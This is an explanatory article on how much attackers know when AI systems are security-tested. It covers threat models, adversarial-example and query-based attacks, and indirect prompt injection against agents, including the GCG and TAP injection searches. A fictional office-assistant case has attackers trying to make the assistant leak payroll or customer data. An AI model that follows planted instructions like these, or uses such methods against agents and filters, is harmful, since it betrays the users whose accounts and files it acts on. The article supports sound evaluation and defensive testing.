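# Black-box and gray-box testing of AI systems: attacker knowledge, reconnaissance and fair evaluation

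## What attacker knowledge means in security testing

Black-box, gray-box and white-box testing differ in how much the tester knows about the inside of a system. A black-box tester can send inputs and see outputs but knows nothing about what happens in between. A white-box tester has full access, which for an AI system includes any defenses around the model and the model's weights (the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine its output). A gray-box tester knows some of this, such as the model's name, the tools it can use or the task a user has given it, but not the weights.

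The distinction matters most in adversarial testing, where the tester acts as an attacker. A system that withstands an attacker who knows little about it may fail against one who knows more. A test result is therefore hard to interpret without a threat model, which is a written statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge, abilities and resources. Below, "the target" means the whole AI system under test, made up of the model and the software, tools and data around it.

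### Software testing and penetration testing

The labels come from software engineering, where they had nothing to do with attackers. To test a web shop that accepts discount codes, a black-box tester enters a code and compares the total with the price in the specification. A white-box tester reads the program, notices that it treats an empty basket as a special case, and writes a test for that case. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes white-box from gray-box testing by the degree of knowledge involved. Its entry for *comprehensive testing* equates white-box testing with "explicit and substantial knowledge" of the internal structure, while its entry for *focused testing* equates gray-box testing with "some knowledge".

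A penetration test is an attack that a computer system's owner authorizes in order to find weaknesses before an intruder does. US government agencies and their contractors were already using "tiger teams" to test shared computers this way in the 1970s. Penetration testers label a test by how much the client tells them beforehand. In the PCI Security Standards Council's *Penetration Testing Guidance* (2015), which is written for businesses that handle payment cards, the client gives a black-box tester no information, a gray-box tester partial details, and a white-box tester full details of the network and applications.

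An outsider sees the web shop's catalogue, search box and login page. A tester with a customer login also reaches the basket, the checkout and the order history, and can test whether changing an order number brings up somebody else's order. A tester with the source code can read how the shop checks who owns an order and go straight to the one page where the programmers forgot the check. Most testers would call these positions black-box, gray-box and white-box, but usage varies. For example, a web security book from Feisty Duck classifies an attacker who has obtained the source code as gray-box.

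One of the Council's illustrative cases concerns a clothing retailer with three online brands. The tester first searched public records and found a disaster-recovery site, which the client then added to the test. The tester next surveyed the shop's pages with and without a login. The client also agreed to lift any blocks imposed by its intrusion prevention system, because the schedule left no time to get around them. One finding was that the recovery site had no intrusion prevention switched on.

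The Council saw very little value in pure black-box tests for payment-card security, since a tester who starts with no information may need more time and money to cover the same ground. It clarified its advice on this point in 2017. NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2008) advises that when the same people test from both outside and inside, the outside test should come first, because inside information that a real adversary would lack makes the outside test less valid. Both pieces of advice are sound, for different purposes. Information helps a tester find as many flaws as possible, but it makes the results an unreliable estimate of what a particular outsider could achieve.

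### How machine learning took over the terms

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as spam and legitimate mail. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) dates the first research on fooling classifiers to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon after them Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes to a spam email could get it past a filter and leave it readable. Researchers then borrowed from security engineering and cryptography, including the practice of stating what the attacker knows. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017, first published in 2013) compared two attackers. One had perfect knowledge, including the trained classifier itself. The other knew the classifier's type and the features it used, but had neither the trained classifier nor its training data, and so had to train a surrogate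 model, a stand-in for the target, on similar data.

Image classifiers brought the subject much wider attention. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took photographs that a neural network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce a label of their own choosing. The changes were almost invisible, and the network labelled a whole series of altered pictures "ostrich". They called such inputs adversarial examples. A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, published a much faster method:

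η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label and θ the network's weights. J is the cost, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The gradient ∇ₓ J gives the direction in which changing each pixel raises the cost. The attacker moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in that direction, and η is the resulting change to the image. These changes add up because they all raise the cost. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, they shift the model's score by εmn, so the effect grows with the number of pixels. With ε at 0.25, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, the method raised the error rate of a simple classifier of handwritten digits to 99.9%. It is a white-box attack because computing the gradient directly requires the weights θ.

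Attacks from outside became plausible because adversarial examples made for one model can also fool another. In digit experiments by Szegedy and colleagues, such examples caused error rates from 2% to 87.1% on models they were not made for. An attacker could therefore create examples on a surrogate model and use them against the target, which is called a transfer attack.

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) describes such attacks on commercial services through an API, the interface by which one program sends requests to another. The simulated attacker saw only the label that the service returned for each input. The attacker started with a small set of images, asked the service to label them, trained a surrogate model on the labels, used the surrogate to generate more informative images, and repeated the cycle. Adversarial examples built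 on the finished surrogate then fooled a classifier hosted by MetaMind 84.24% of the time, one hosted by Amazon 96.19% of the time, and one hosted by Google 88.94% of the time. These results are old and are not evidence about current language models, but they show that keeping a model behind an API does not by itself stop attackers from exploiting its weaknesses.

However, "black-box" described only the information that the attack used. The researchers had more, because the services had trained these models for the researchers' own accounts. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) points out that the Google service in question was meant for training on a customer's own data, unlike Google's ready-made image recognition service. Biggio and Roli make the more general objection that even a "zero-knowledge" attacker knows what the system is for and roughly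 what it takes in. For example, if a malware detector watches what a program does when it runs, adding code that never runs won't hide the malware, so an attacker needs to know at least that the detector works this way. Papernot and colleagues likewise grant that their attacker must know what kind of input the classifier expects and what kind of answer it gives.

Black-box attackers also differ in what they can do. Chakraborty, Alam and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences*, distinguish an attacker who chooses the inputs and sees the answers from one who can only collect existing pairs of inputs and answers. They call the first kind "adaptive", but in the testing of defenses, an adaptive attack is usually one that the attacker designs or revises with a specific defense in mind.

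### Jailbreaks and indirect prompt injection

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Developers train it further so that the continuation is a useful reply. An agent is a language model with tools. Surrounding software lets it search the web, open files, send email or make purchases, and returns the results so that it can choose the next step. Two kinds of attack on these systems are relevant here, and they differ in the attacker's position.

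In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to get a chatbot to give an answer that its developer has trained it to refuse. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party and the user is usually the victim. The attacker hides instructions in content, such as an email or a web page, and waits for an agent to read it while working for someone else. If the agent follows the instructions, it may send out a private file or buy the wrong thing with the user's permissions.

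A jailbreaker's position is similar to that of the attacker in the API experiments. The jailbreaker writes the whole request, sees the reply and can rephrase after a refusal, but does not know the model's weights, the operator's hidden instructions or the filters that check inputs and outputs.

Someone who plants an instruction in a product review at the web shop is in a worse position in most respects. They don't know whether any agent will open the review, whether its user has asked it to compare raincoats or return a pair of shoes, or whether it can spend money or only read. They may have a single chance and never learn how it went. Knowing the model's weights might help with the wording, but answering these questions takes instance knowledge, which is knowledge of the particular task, files or people involved when the attack lands. A supplier who knows that a customer's agent goes through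 the invoices every Friday has some instance knowledge, and can write a false invoice that fits the job the agent is doing.

### Attack success rate

The usual measure for both kinds of attack is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts in which the attacker achieves their goal. Suppose testers try 50 test cases on a shopping agent, with four attempts at each, and succeed in 30 of the 200 attempts. The ASR is 15%. Other equally natural success rates can be calculated from the same experiment. If the 30 successes fall in 20 of the 50 cases, an attacker with four tries succeeds in 40% of cases. If the agent opened the page with the planted text in only 120 of the 200 attempts, the attack succeeded in 25% of the attempts in which it could have worked.

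The success rate also depends on how the attacker's goal is defined. Papernot and colleagues counted any wrong label as a success. If they had required one particular wrong label, as in the ostrich pictures, some of their successes would have counted as failures.

### Kerckhoffs's principle and the tester's assumptions

Cryptographers settled in the nineteenth century on how much to assume an attacker knows. In 1883, the Dutch linguist August Kerckhoffs published six requirements for military ciphers. The second was that a system must cause no trouble if the enemy steals it (Petitcolas, 2023, *Kerckhoffs' Principle*). The mathematician Claude Shannon later restated this as "the enemy knows the system." Cryptographers who follow this principle treat everything about the design as public and rely on the key alone for security.

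Engineers adopted the rule for practical reasons. METU's *Data Protection and Security* course notes list two: secrets are hard to keep while algorithms are hard to change, and small design mistakes are so easy to make that a cipher benefits from open review. An army can replace a stolen key overnight, but replacing a cipher that every unit uses takes far longer. Petitcolas argues more generally that any secret in a security system is a possible point of failure, so designers should rely on few secrets and make them easy to replace.

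The rule is harder to apply to an AI system because it is not obvious what counts as the key. Passwords and access tokens do. The choice of model, the operator's hidden instructions and the rules of a filter are parts of the design, so a tester who follows Kerckhoffs would assume that the attacker knows them. People still dispute, though, whether keeping a defense secret gives some protection in practice. A closed model's weights are hard to classify because their owner keeps them secret, like a key, but cannot change them as easily as a key.

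One option is to assume that the attacker knows everything about the system. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure! (2017)*, a study of Android malware detection, acknowledges that attackers will seldom learn a classifier's trained parameters. It still recommends the full-knowledge test because that test gives an upper bound on the damage, which testers can compare with the results for attackers who know less. This bound is reliable only if the attack is well designed, because a clumsy attack with full access can do less damage than a skilled one without it.

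The worst case also doesn't show how likely an attack is. For the shopping agent, the worst case is an attacker who knows the customer's exact request and the day of the purchase. Testing against that attacker reveals little about the risk from a stranger who posts a review and hopes it works. Testing only against the stranger would miss the risk from the supplier with the Friday invoices. NIST also notes that testers, unlike real attackers, cannot take as long as they need. Some of what a client tells a tester at the start therefore just replaces weeks of research that a patient attacker would do anyway.

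The tester therefore has to decide item by item what to assume the attacker knows. For the shopping agent, the list might include the model's name, its tools, the operator's instructions, the filter and the customer's current order. For each item, the tester needs to ask how this attacker would learn it and how much effort that would take.

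## Writing a threat model for an AI system

Listing what an attacker knows item by item takes longer than labeling a test plan "gray-box", but it is worth the effort. Researchers disagree about what the label covers, and two attackers with the same label can differ in most of the factors that determine whether an attack works.

### Competing definitions of gray-box

NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (2025) provides the closest thing to official definitions. It counts the training data as part of white-box knowledge and defines gray-box as everything between white-box and black-box. Its gray-box examples vary widely. One attacker knows the model's architecture (how its parts fit together) but not the weights. Another knows the weights but not the training data. Others have data similar to the training data and know which input features the model uses.

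NIST wrote these definitions for predictive AI, meaning systems that classify or forecast. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues, 2026) covers robots controlled by a language model and defines the attacker's knowledge and access component by component. Its gray-box attacker might know which language model plans the robot's actions and how to call it, but has no access to the motor controllers or the hardware safety filters.

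Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, follow Kerckhoffs's principle and assume that every attacker knows the agent's whole design, including its prompt templates, tools and tool-call format. They have no gray-box category and use "black-box" to describe only the attacker's access to the model, so an attacker who knows the whole design but can only query the model still counts as black-box.

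The same attacker can get different labels. Suppose someone knows the shopping agent's model, tools and hidden instructions, and can query the model through its API. Hofer and colleagues would call this attacker black-box, while most penetration testers would say gray-box. Now suppose someone downloads an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, but knows nothing about the training data. This is white-box access for Hofer and colleagues, but gray-box by one of NIST's examples. Anyone who compares a "black-box" success rate from one paper with a "gray-box" rate from another may therefore be wrong about which attacker knew more.

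NIST may settle some of this in the successor to its taxonomy. It announced a draft on 9 November 2026, with comments open until 18 December (NIST, 2026). The draft focuses on attacks on agents and keeps the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge as separate headings. Until NIST finalizes it, a test report can avoid the problem by stating its assumptions and using the label as shorthand for them.

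### Queries, feedback and data

Attackers vary a great deal even within the black-box category. *SoK* (Suya, Suri et al., 2023) surveys 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and sorts them by four assumptions about the attacker. The counts only cover research up to 2023, on systems much simpler than agents, but the four assumptions apply well to agents too.

Query access is the ability to try inputs on the target before sending the final one. An attacker without it has only one-way communication, like a malware author who cannot run the victim's detector. Other attackers can query the target, but rate limits, fees or fear of arousing suspicion may restrict them to a few queries. The attacker with the most query access has the model on their own hardware, in an encrypted enclave that hides the weights, and can query it as often as they like.

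Feedback varies in detail. A face-recognition service might return only "match" or "no match". Many commercial classifiers return confidence scores for the few most likely labels, and some return a score for every label.

The remaining two assumptions concern the quality and quantity of the attacker's own data. Quality depends on how much the data overlaps with the target's training data, and quantity is sufficient if the attacker can train a useful surrogate model with that data. Suya and colleagues treat a published model as a form of data, because an attacker who downloads a classifier trained on pictures like the target's benefits from those pictures without having them.

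These distinctions give 24 combinations, and half of them contained no attacks. No attack assumed that the attacker had plenty of data that overlapped only partly, or not at all, with the target's training data. Suya and colleagues consider this perhaps the most relevant case in practice, because attackers can easily collect many vaguely similar images from the internet but can rarely sample from a company's private training set. They also think an attacker facing a deployed service is most likely to see scores for only the top few labels, yet only one attack was designed for this case.

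They then tried to fill part of that gap. They took a strong attack that needs every score and adapted it to use only the top one, with a limit of 100,000 queries. The adapted attack clearly outperformed the one existing attack for that setting, but mostly did worse than an attack that uses only the label. The extra information had not helped because nobody had yet worked out how to use it well.

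An attacker using indirect prompt injection most closely matches the malware author with one-way communication on this grid. Feedback on an agent can range from nothing to a full transcript with every tool call. The attacker's data might be old correspondence with the victim, and the published model might be an open-weight language model the attacker can use to practice the attack.

### Access to the model and knowledge of the task

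An image classifier always does the same job, so the grid doesn't cover what a user has asked an agent to do. Hofer and colleagues add a separate axis for this. Their first axis is access to the model, either white-box (weights and gradients) or black-box (queries and text replies), and their second is instance knowledge. A "single-task" attacker knows the user's exact request and the state of the environment, such as filenames and recipients' addresses. A "task-universal" attacker knows only the general kind of work, such as handling email, and looks for one piece of planted text that will work across many requests.

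Their formulas make the difference precise. Let *x* be the planted text and *f* everything else in the agent's input, including the operator's instructions, the user's request and the descriptions of the tools. C(*f*, *x*) is the complete input with the planted text in its place, and *y* is the output the attacker wants. The single-task attacker looks for

x̂ = arg maxₓ P_θ(y | C(f, x))

which is the text that makes *y* most probable for a model with weights θ. The task-universal attacker doesn't know *f*. They collect *k* representative cases, each with its own *fᵢ* and *yᵢ*, and look for the text that does best over all of them:

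x̂ = arg maxₓ Σᵢ P_θ(yᵢ | C(fᵢ, x)), with i running from 1 to k

Instance knowledge concerns *f*, and access to the model concerns θ. An attacker can have either without the other.

An attacker can succeed without knowing *f* because, as Hofer and colleagues point out, the agent's input already contains most of what an attack needs, such as the names of the tools and the current state of the files. The planted text only has to get the model to use that information. In their experiments, general-purpose injections did at least as well as tailored ones.

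After every attempt, their "black-box" attacker, a program that wrote the injections, also received a score, the agent's full reply and any tool calls the injection had triggered. A real attacker could get this feedback by rebuilding the agent on the same commercial model, but only if they knew the agent's instructions and tools. The generous assumption that the attacker knows the design therefore helps justify the generous assumption about feedback. To model an attacker who doesn't know the design, a tester would have to change both entries in the threat model.

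### Knowledge and capability

Knowing where a file is, or being able to read it, adds to an attacker's knowledge but does not give the attacker the capability to change it. *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (Aryal, Gupta and Abdelsalam, 2021) describes an attacker by the parts of the detector open to attack and by the attacker's knowledge, capability and goal. However much malware authors know about a detector, they can make only changes that leave the malware working. NIST also lists capabilities separately from knowledge. The capabilities include query access and control over training data, source code and the inputs to a deployed model. NIST adds that seeing the data or code can strengthen an attack even when the attacker cannot alter them.

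The most detailed breakdown for agents comes from Yang, Bibi and colleagues (2026), in *APEX-Harm*, a benchmark released in October 2026. Its agents do finance, consulting and legal work in simulated offices with 115 to 328 files per task, plus email, calendar and chat. The attacker is somebody who shares part of that workspace. Yang and colleagues describe each attack by five items:

- Task keywords: the attacker knows three or four words from the user's request, such as a company's name and the type of analysis, perhaps from office conversation.
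- Tool-interface knowledge: the attacker knows how the agent's tools work and can write programs that call them. The tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to software.
- Write access: the attacker can create files in places they share with the user.
- Live monitoring: the attacker can run a background program that watches file activity while the agent works, and alters files the attacker already has permission to change.
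- User authorization: the user has told the agent to follow instructions in the workspace or to run a particular script, without knowing that an attacker controls it.

They combine the items as follows.

| Attack | Task keywords | Tool interface | Write access | Live monitoring | User authorization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instructions | Yes | No | Files, email, chat, calendar | No | No |
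| Planted script | Yes | Yes | Text files and scripts | No | No |
| Instructions inserted while the agent works | No | No | Files | Yes | No |
| Script inserted while the agent works | No | Yes | Text files and scripts | Yes | No |
| The same, with the user's permission to follow file instructions | No | Yes | Text files and scripts | Yes | Yes |
| Replacement of a script the user needs for the task | Yes | Yes | Scripts | No | Yes |
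| General-purpose script from the attacker, which the user asks the agent to run | No | Yes | Scripts | No | Yes |

The first and third rows show that a capability can substitute for knowledge. An attacker who plants a file in advance uses the keywords to choose a name that will attract the agent. Live monitoring makes the keywords unnecessary, because the background program can detect which files the agent opens and replace one that the agent is likely to open again.

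It is easy to overestimate how much an attacker gains from knowing a tool's interface. Yang and colleagues note that MCP interfaces are often public, and that knowing how to call the email tool does not let anyone log in to the victim's account. The attacker's script still has to run with the agent's permissions. If a threat model specifies only that the attacker knows the tools, it is unclear whether the attacker can also log in, and a careless test might provide working credentials.

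User authorization describes the user's request, not the attacker's knowledge or capabilities. It still belongs in the threat model because it changes what counts as a mistake by the agent. For example, an agent that runs an unknown script it happens to find has behaved differently from one that runs the script its user named.

Yang and colleagues also checked that the attacker needs the agent. The background program cannot read the user's request, open protected files or use the victim's accounts, so it cannot achieve the attack's goal alone. Without this check, a benchmark can count an attack as successful even when the attacker could have achieved the same result without the agent.

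### The defense, the goal and the budget

NIST counts knowledge of a system's defenses as part of white-box knowledge. For agents, it is better to list it separately, because a closed model may use an open-source filter that anyone can study, while the owner of an open-weight model may keep its filter secret. The threat model should state whether the attacker knows that a defense exists, knows which one it is, and can run a copy of it. An attacker with a copy can redesign the attack around the defense before trying it on the target.

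The attacker's goal should be specific enough for a program or a person to check. "Leak confidential data" is too vague because testers could disagree about whether a half-finished email in the drafts folder counts. NIST sorts goals for predictive systems into disrupting a service, making it give wrong results, and extracting private information. These categories are useful for organizing goals but too broad to serve as test criteria. Hofer and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the agent carries out the attacker's actions, which they verify by inspecting the simulated environment afterwards. APEX-Harm has 24 goals, and for those that involve disclosing information within the company, the checks cover both where the information went and whether it was the protected information.

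An attack budget needs separate limits for practice and live attempts. An attacker with a copy of the agent may rehearse thousands of times and then send a single email, while one without a copy has only the live attempts, and each failure may alert the victim. The budget should also include time and computing power. Suya and colleagues criticize the habit of giving competing transfer attacks the same number of optimization steps, since a real attacker would care which one succeeds most often in the time available.

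### A worked example: an office assistant

A threat model can be clear and still describe an attacker the system's owner is unlikely to face. Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026), in *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, reviewed 85 papers on agent security and scored them from 0 to 5 on several qualities. The average was 4.1 for clarity of the threat model and 2.9 for real-world applicability. One reviewer did most of the coding, so the exact figures don't mean much, but the gap is a good reason to write an explanation next to every entry in a threat model.

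In a fictional example, the office manager of a furniture maker uses an AI assistant. The assistant reads her email and the files on the shared drive, and can send email from her account. It can also open the payroll folder, which is closed to everyone else in the office. It runs on a commercial model, and a filter checks incoming text for planted instructions. The company wants to test the assistant against three attackers: a stranger who sends the same email to thousands of firms, a timber supplier, and a colleague in the sales department.

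None of the three has the model's weights, because the developer offers the model only through an API. The other entries differ.

| | Stranger | Supplier | Colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | A customer list, sent to an outside address, because such lists sell | Rival suppliers' quotes, which would help with the next bid | The payroll file, which he has no permission to open |
| Knowledge of the design | The general features of popular assistants, from advertisements and manuals | The product's name, which appears at the foot of the emails it writes | The model's name, the tools and the office rules for using them, because he has the same assistant |
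| Instance knowledge | None, since the email goes to thousands of firms | The monthly invoice check and its usual date, from years of dealings | Project names, filenames and deadlines, from meetings and the shared drive |
| Knowledge of the defense | A guess that some filter exists, since vendors advertise them | That a filter exists, because it once blocked a harmless invoice | The filter's name, from a notice to all staff, but not its settings |
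| Practice queries | Many, on a subscription of their own | Many, since the supplier can subscribe too | Some, on his own assistant, though the company logs them |
| Feedback from the manager's assistant | None, unless a customer list arrives | The replies it writes to the supplier's emails | Changes to shared files, and whatever the manager mentions at lunch |
| Own data | Generic business emails from the internet, having had no contact with the firm | Real correspondence with the manager, kept for the accounts | Many of the files the assistant reads, because he works on them |
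| Write access | The manager's inbox, because anyone can email her | Her inbox, including invoices that she expects and opens | Her inbox, her calendar and the shared folders, which his job requires |
| Live monitoring | None, without an account on the company's network | None, for the same reason | Possible, because he could leave a program running that watches the shared folders |
| User authorization | None, because she has no reason to refer the assistant to a stranger's email | Some, because she tells it to follow the payment details on invoices | Often, because she tells it to work through meeting notes that he can edit |
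| Budget | Weeks of preparation and one email per firm, because the cost is spread over thousands of firms | A few attempts, because discovery would cost the supplier a customer | One or two attempts, because the logs would identify him |

All three attackers are black-box on Hofer and colleagues' first axis, because none of them has the weights. Only the colleague knows nearly as much about the design as Hofer and colleagues' definition assumes. He would be nearest to white on a scale from black to white, but he is not the strongest attacker in every respect. The stranger can rehearse unobserved for weeks and loses nothing if an attempt fails. Testing against the colleague alone would therefore not cover the other two.

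Some entries depend on others. Each of the stranger's practice queries is less useful than one of the colleague's, because the stranger rehearses on a copy with guessed instructions and none of the firm's files, while the colleague practises on a close match to the real assistant. If an employee posted the assistant's configuration on a public website, the stranger would know more about the design and could practise more effectively, but would still know nothing about the manager's current task. Switching to an open-weight model would give all three attackers the weights but would not change their instance knowledge.

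The colleague's goal needs the check that Yang et al. made. He can already read the shared drive, so an experiment in which the assistant sends him a file from it would prove nothing. The payroll file is a suitable goal because he can get it only through the assistant, which works with the manager's permissions.

Several of the reasons are guesses, and the company should mark them as such. For example, the supplier may never have noticed the product's name in the emails. The testers could ask the person who deals with the supplier, or run the test with and without that item. If the two results are close, the guess doesn't matter.

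The table also determines how to run each test. When acting as the supplier, the testers may read the old correspondence and time their email to coincide with the invoice check, but they must not see the assistant's transcripts between attempts. When acting as the stranger, they should send the email to an ordinary, crowded inbox and let the assistant open it or not. Yang and colleagues note that earlier benchmarks commonly put the planted text where they expected the agent to read it. Doing that here would give the stranger knowledge that the table rules out. Because the assistant may never read the stranger's email, the testers should also record the exposure rate, the share of runs in which it does.

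## Running an attack with only query access

None of the three attackers in the furniture maker's table has the model's weights. Such an attacker can build the attack on another model and hope it also works on the target, or send trial inputs to the target and use the outputs to improve them. Researchers developed both approaches on image classifiers, where each step is simple arithmetic, and later adapted them to language models.

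### Building the attack on another model

A transfer attack works to the extent that the surrogate and the target make similar mistakes, so attackers try to avoid changes that exploit a quirk of one surrogate. According to Suya and colleagues, common ways to do this include attacking several surrogates at once and randomly transforming the image during the search to keep only changes that still work after the transformations.

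It is hard to know when to stop a transfer attack. In their 2023 experiments, the altered images fooled the surrogates almost immediately, but success against the target kept rising. One attack's success rate rose from under 20% to nearly 80% when they let it run longer. A tester who stops as soon as the surrogate gives the wrong answer can therefore badly underestimate the attack.

Altered images still transfer to current commercial models that accept both pictures and text. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (October 2026) reports that attacks built on surrogates succeeded 66.7% of the time on average against three GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Such attacks aim to make a model respond to one picture as if it were another, and researchers count a success when the response matches the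 second picture closely enough.

Success rates depend heavily on the required similarity. In *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026), they fall as the requirement gets stricter, and some responses that match the attacker's picture still mention details of the original. With a strict threshold of 0.8, the best attack in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) succeeded 17.7% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 30.7% on Claude 4.7. The 66.7% is good evidence that images transfer, but it doesn't mean that the models mistook one picture for the other in two-thirds of cases.

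Using more than one surrogate helps a lot. In *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), attacks on the older GPT-4o succeeded 13% of the time with one surrogate, 16% with another and 41% with both. Adding two more surrogates raised the rate by only four points. Shared components may explain part of this. Many of these attacks use surrogates from the CLIP family, openly available models that match images with captions. The paper's attack succeeded 82% of the time on a CLIP image encoder, which turns a picture into numbers, but only 39% to 52% of the time on three alternatives. These rough figures suggest that an attacker gains from guessing which encoder the target resembles.

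### Estimating a gradient from queries

An attacker who can query the target may not need a surrogate at all. Suppose the target returns a confidence score for every label, and let f(x) be its score for the correct label of image x. Without the weights, the attacker cannot compute the gradient of f directly, but can measure a slope by changing the image slightly and asking again:

slope of f in direction u ≈ [f(x + μu) − f(x)] / μ

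Here u lists how much to change each pixel, and μ is a small step size. This is the finite-difference formula. If the score starts at 0.800 and the attacker raises one pixel at a time by 0.01, two queries might give:

Pixel 1: (0.797 − 0.800) / 0.01 = −0.3
Pixel 2: (0.801 − 0.800) / 0.01 = +0.1

Brightening the first pixel and darkening the second should both lower the score. The attacker makes a small change like this, measures again, and repeats the process until another label has the highest score.

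Going pixel by pixel is expensive. A color image of 299 by 299 pixels contains 268,203 values, so a single full gradient would take more than a quarter of a million queries. Mahmood and Rathbun (2021), in *Back in Black*, describe a cheaper estimate that changes all the pixels at once in R random directions and averages the results:

∇f(x) ≈ (1/R) Σⱼ ([f(x + μuⱼ) − f(x)] / μ) · uⱼ, with j running from 1 to R

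The average weights each direction by how much it changes the score. With a few dozen directions the estimate is noisy, but the attacker only needs to move roughly the right way.

Random search doesn't use a gradient. The Square Attack, one of the best-known examples, covers the image with faint vertical stripes, then adds a faint colored square at a random position. The attacker keeps the square if it moves the score in the desired direction, and otherwise discards it and tries another. Mahmood and Rathbun report that on two datasets of small images, the Square Attack succeeded about as often as a standard white-box attack. In the survey by Suya and colleagues, random search tends to work better when the attacker has a fixed limit on how much the image may change, and gradient estimation tends to work better when the attacker wants to make the change as small as possible.

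### Attacks that see only the label

Many services return a label without a score. Small changes to the image then usually leave the label the same, such as "raincoat" before and after, so the finite-difference formula gives zero in every direction.

The attacker can get around this by starting with an image that already receives the label they want. The label changes at a boundary somewhere on the line between that image and the original. The attacker tests the midpoint, then the midpoint of the half that contains the boundary, and so on until they locate it. They then look for a direction in which the boundary lies closer to the original, because a closer boundary means a smaller change to the image.

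Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, write this distance as a function of the direction θ:

f(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 for which x + λ · θ/‖θ‖ receives a label the attacker wants

The attacker now has a number to reduce, so finite differences work again. Measuring f exactly takes a series of queries, but the attacker can check whether a slightly different direction is better with only one, by going the same distance in the new direction and seeing whether the label has already changed. The attacker then combines many of these yes-or-no answers to estimate the gradient.

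More detailed feedback used to make attacks much more successful. In 2023, Suya and colleagues reported that the best label-only attack succeeded about 20% of the time with 10,000 queries, while attacks that used every score almost always succeeded with the same number. More feedback doesn't automatically help, though. SignFlip, a label-only attack that keeps the attacker's chosen label as the model's top prediction throughout, mostly beat their adapted version of Square Attack, which also used the top score.

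Label-only attacks have since improved. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) starts from a picture of the target class, makes variations by rotating, cropping, recoloring or adding noise, and uses one query on each resulting direction. On a standard set of small images, the attack produced the chosen label 31.3% of the time within 1,000 queries and 81.0% within 5,000. On ImageNet, a harder set with 1,000 classes, it reached 40.2% within 5,000 queries from one reference picture and 77.4% from thirty. An older attack that used no reference picture never succeeded on ImageNet. These rates are not directly comparable with the 20% from 2023, because the models and the permitted changes differ. The ImageNet results do show that a label-only attacker can gain as much from a set of suitable pictures as from thousands of extra queries.

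Defenses can still make these attacks much harder. When Yuan and colleagues attacked classifiers of small images that had been trained on adversarial examples, the attack success rate within 5,000 queries fell from 81.0% to 5.7%.

### Combining a surrogate with queries

A hybrid attack uses a surrogate to find changes that are likely to work and queries to the target to check which of them do. Some hybrids run a transfer attack first and use queries only on the images that fail to transfer. In one test by Suya and colleagues, this cut the average number of queries from 2,317 to 117. Other hybrids use the target's answers to retrain the surrogate, as Papernot and colleagues did.

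Xu and colleagues measured how much surrogate models help an attacker who sees only labels. They attacked a CLIP model with a limit of 10,000 queries and counted any wrong label as a success. Without a surrogate, an older attack succeeded on 19.4% of images and their improved version on 30.7%. Adding one surrogate to the improved version raised its success rate to 65.8% or 69.1%, depending on the surrogate, and adding both raised it to 78.8%. With both surrogates, the attack reached 48.7% after 2,000 queries, well above what the improved version achieved without them after 10,000.

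The size of this gain matters when a threat model gives the attacker both practice queries and a published model, as the stranger's and the supplier's do. A tester who runs a transfer attack and a query attack separately and reports only the better result could miss most of what such an attacker can achieve.

### Searching for text with GCG and TAP

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An attacker cannot change a word by 0.01 and measure the slope, and most random changes to a sentence do nothing useful. Attacking an agent is harder still, because the attacker has to make it call a particular tool with the right details, not just agree in general terms to help.

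Hofer and colleagues took two methods that researchers had developed for jailbreaks, one white-box and one black-box, and adapted both to indirect prompt injection.

The white-box method is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). The attacker writes the malicious instruction plainly and puts filler tokens around it, 15 before and 15 after in these experiments. They also choose a target sentence in which the agent agrees to carry out the instruction. GCG uses the gradient to find replacements for the filler tokens that should make that sentence more probable. It tries a batch of 256 candidates, keeps the best one and repeats this for 800 steps. The result is usually a plain instruction surrounded by gibberish.

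Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) needs only query access and uses three language models. An attacker model writes several injections, the target processes each one, and a judge model scores the target's response from 1 to 10 by how close it seems to complying. The program drops the lowest-scoring candidates, and the attacker model uses the feedback to write variations on the rest. One search tests about a hundred injections with Hofer and colleagues' settings, which kept at most eight candidates per round for up to five rounds. The injections read like ordinary text. Some imitate an urgent notice from an administrator, while others present the malicious action as a step that the user's own task requires.

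Hofer and colleagues ran the tests in AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated agents for office work, banking, travel and team chat. In each of these four areas, they paired each of five user tasks with each of four attacker goals, for a total of 80 pairs. They ran each search four times and tested every resulting injection six times. TAP used GPT-5 as its attacker model.

| | TAP (queries only) | GCG (needs weights) |
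|---|---|---|
| ASR on Qwen3-4B, general-purpose injections | 45.2% | 24.1% |
| ASR on Qwen3-4B, injections tailored to the task | 44.6% | 23.0% |
| ASR on GPT-5, general-purpose injections | 4.7% | Under 1%, by transfer |
| ASR on GPT-5, tailored injections | 4.5% | Under 1%, by transfer |
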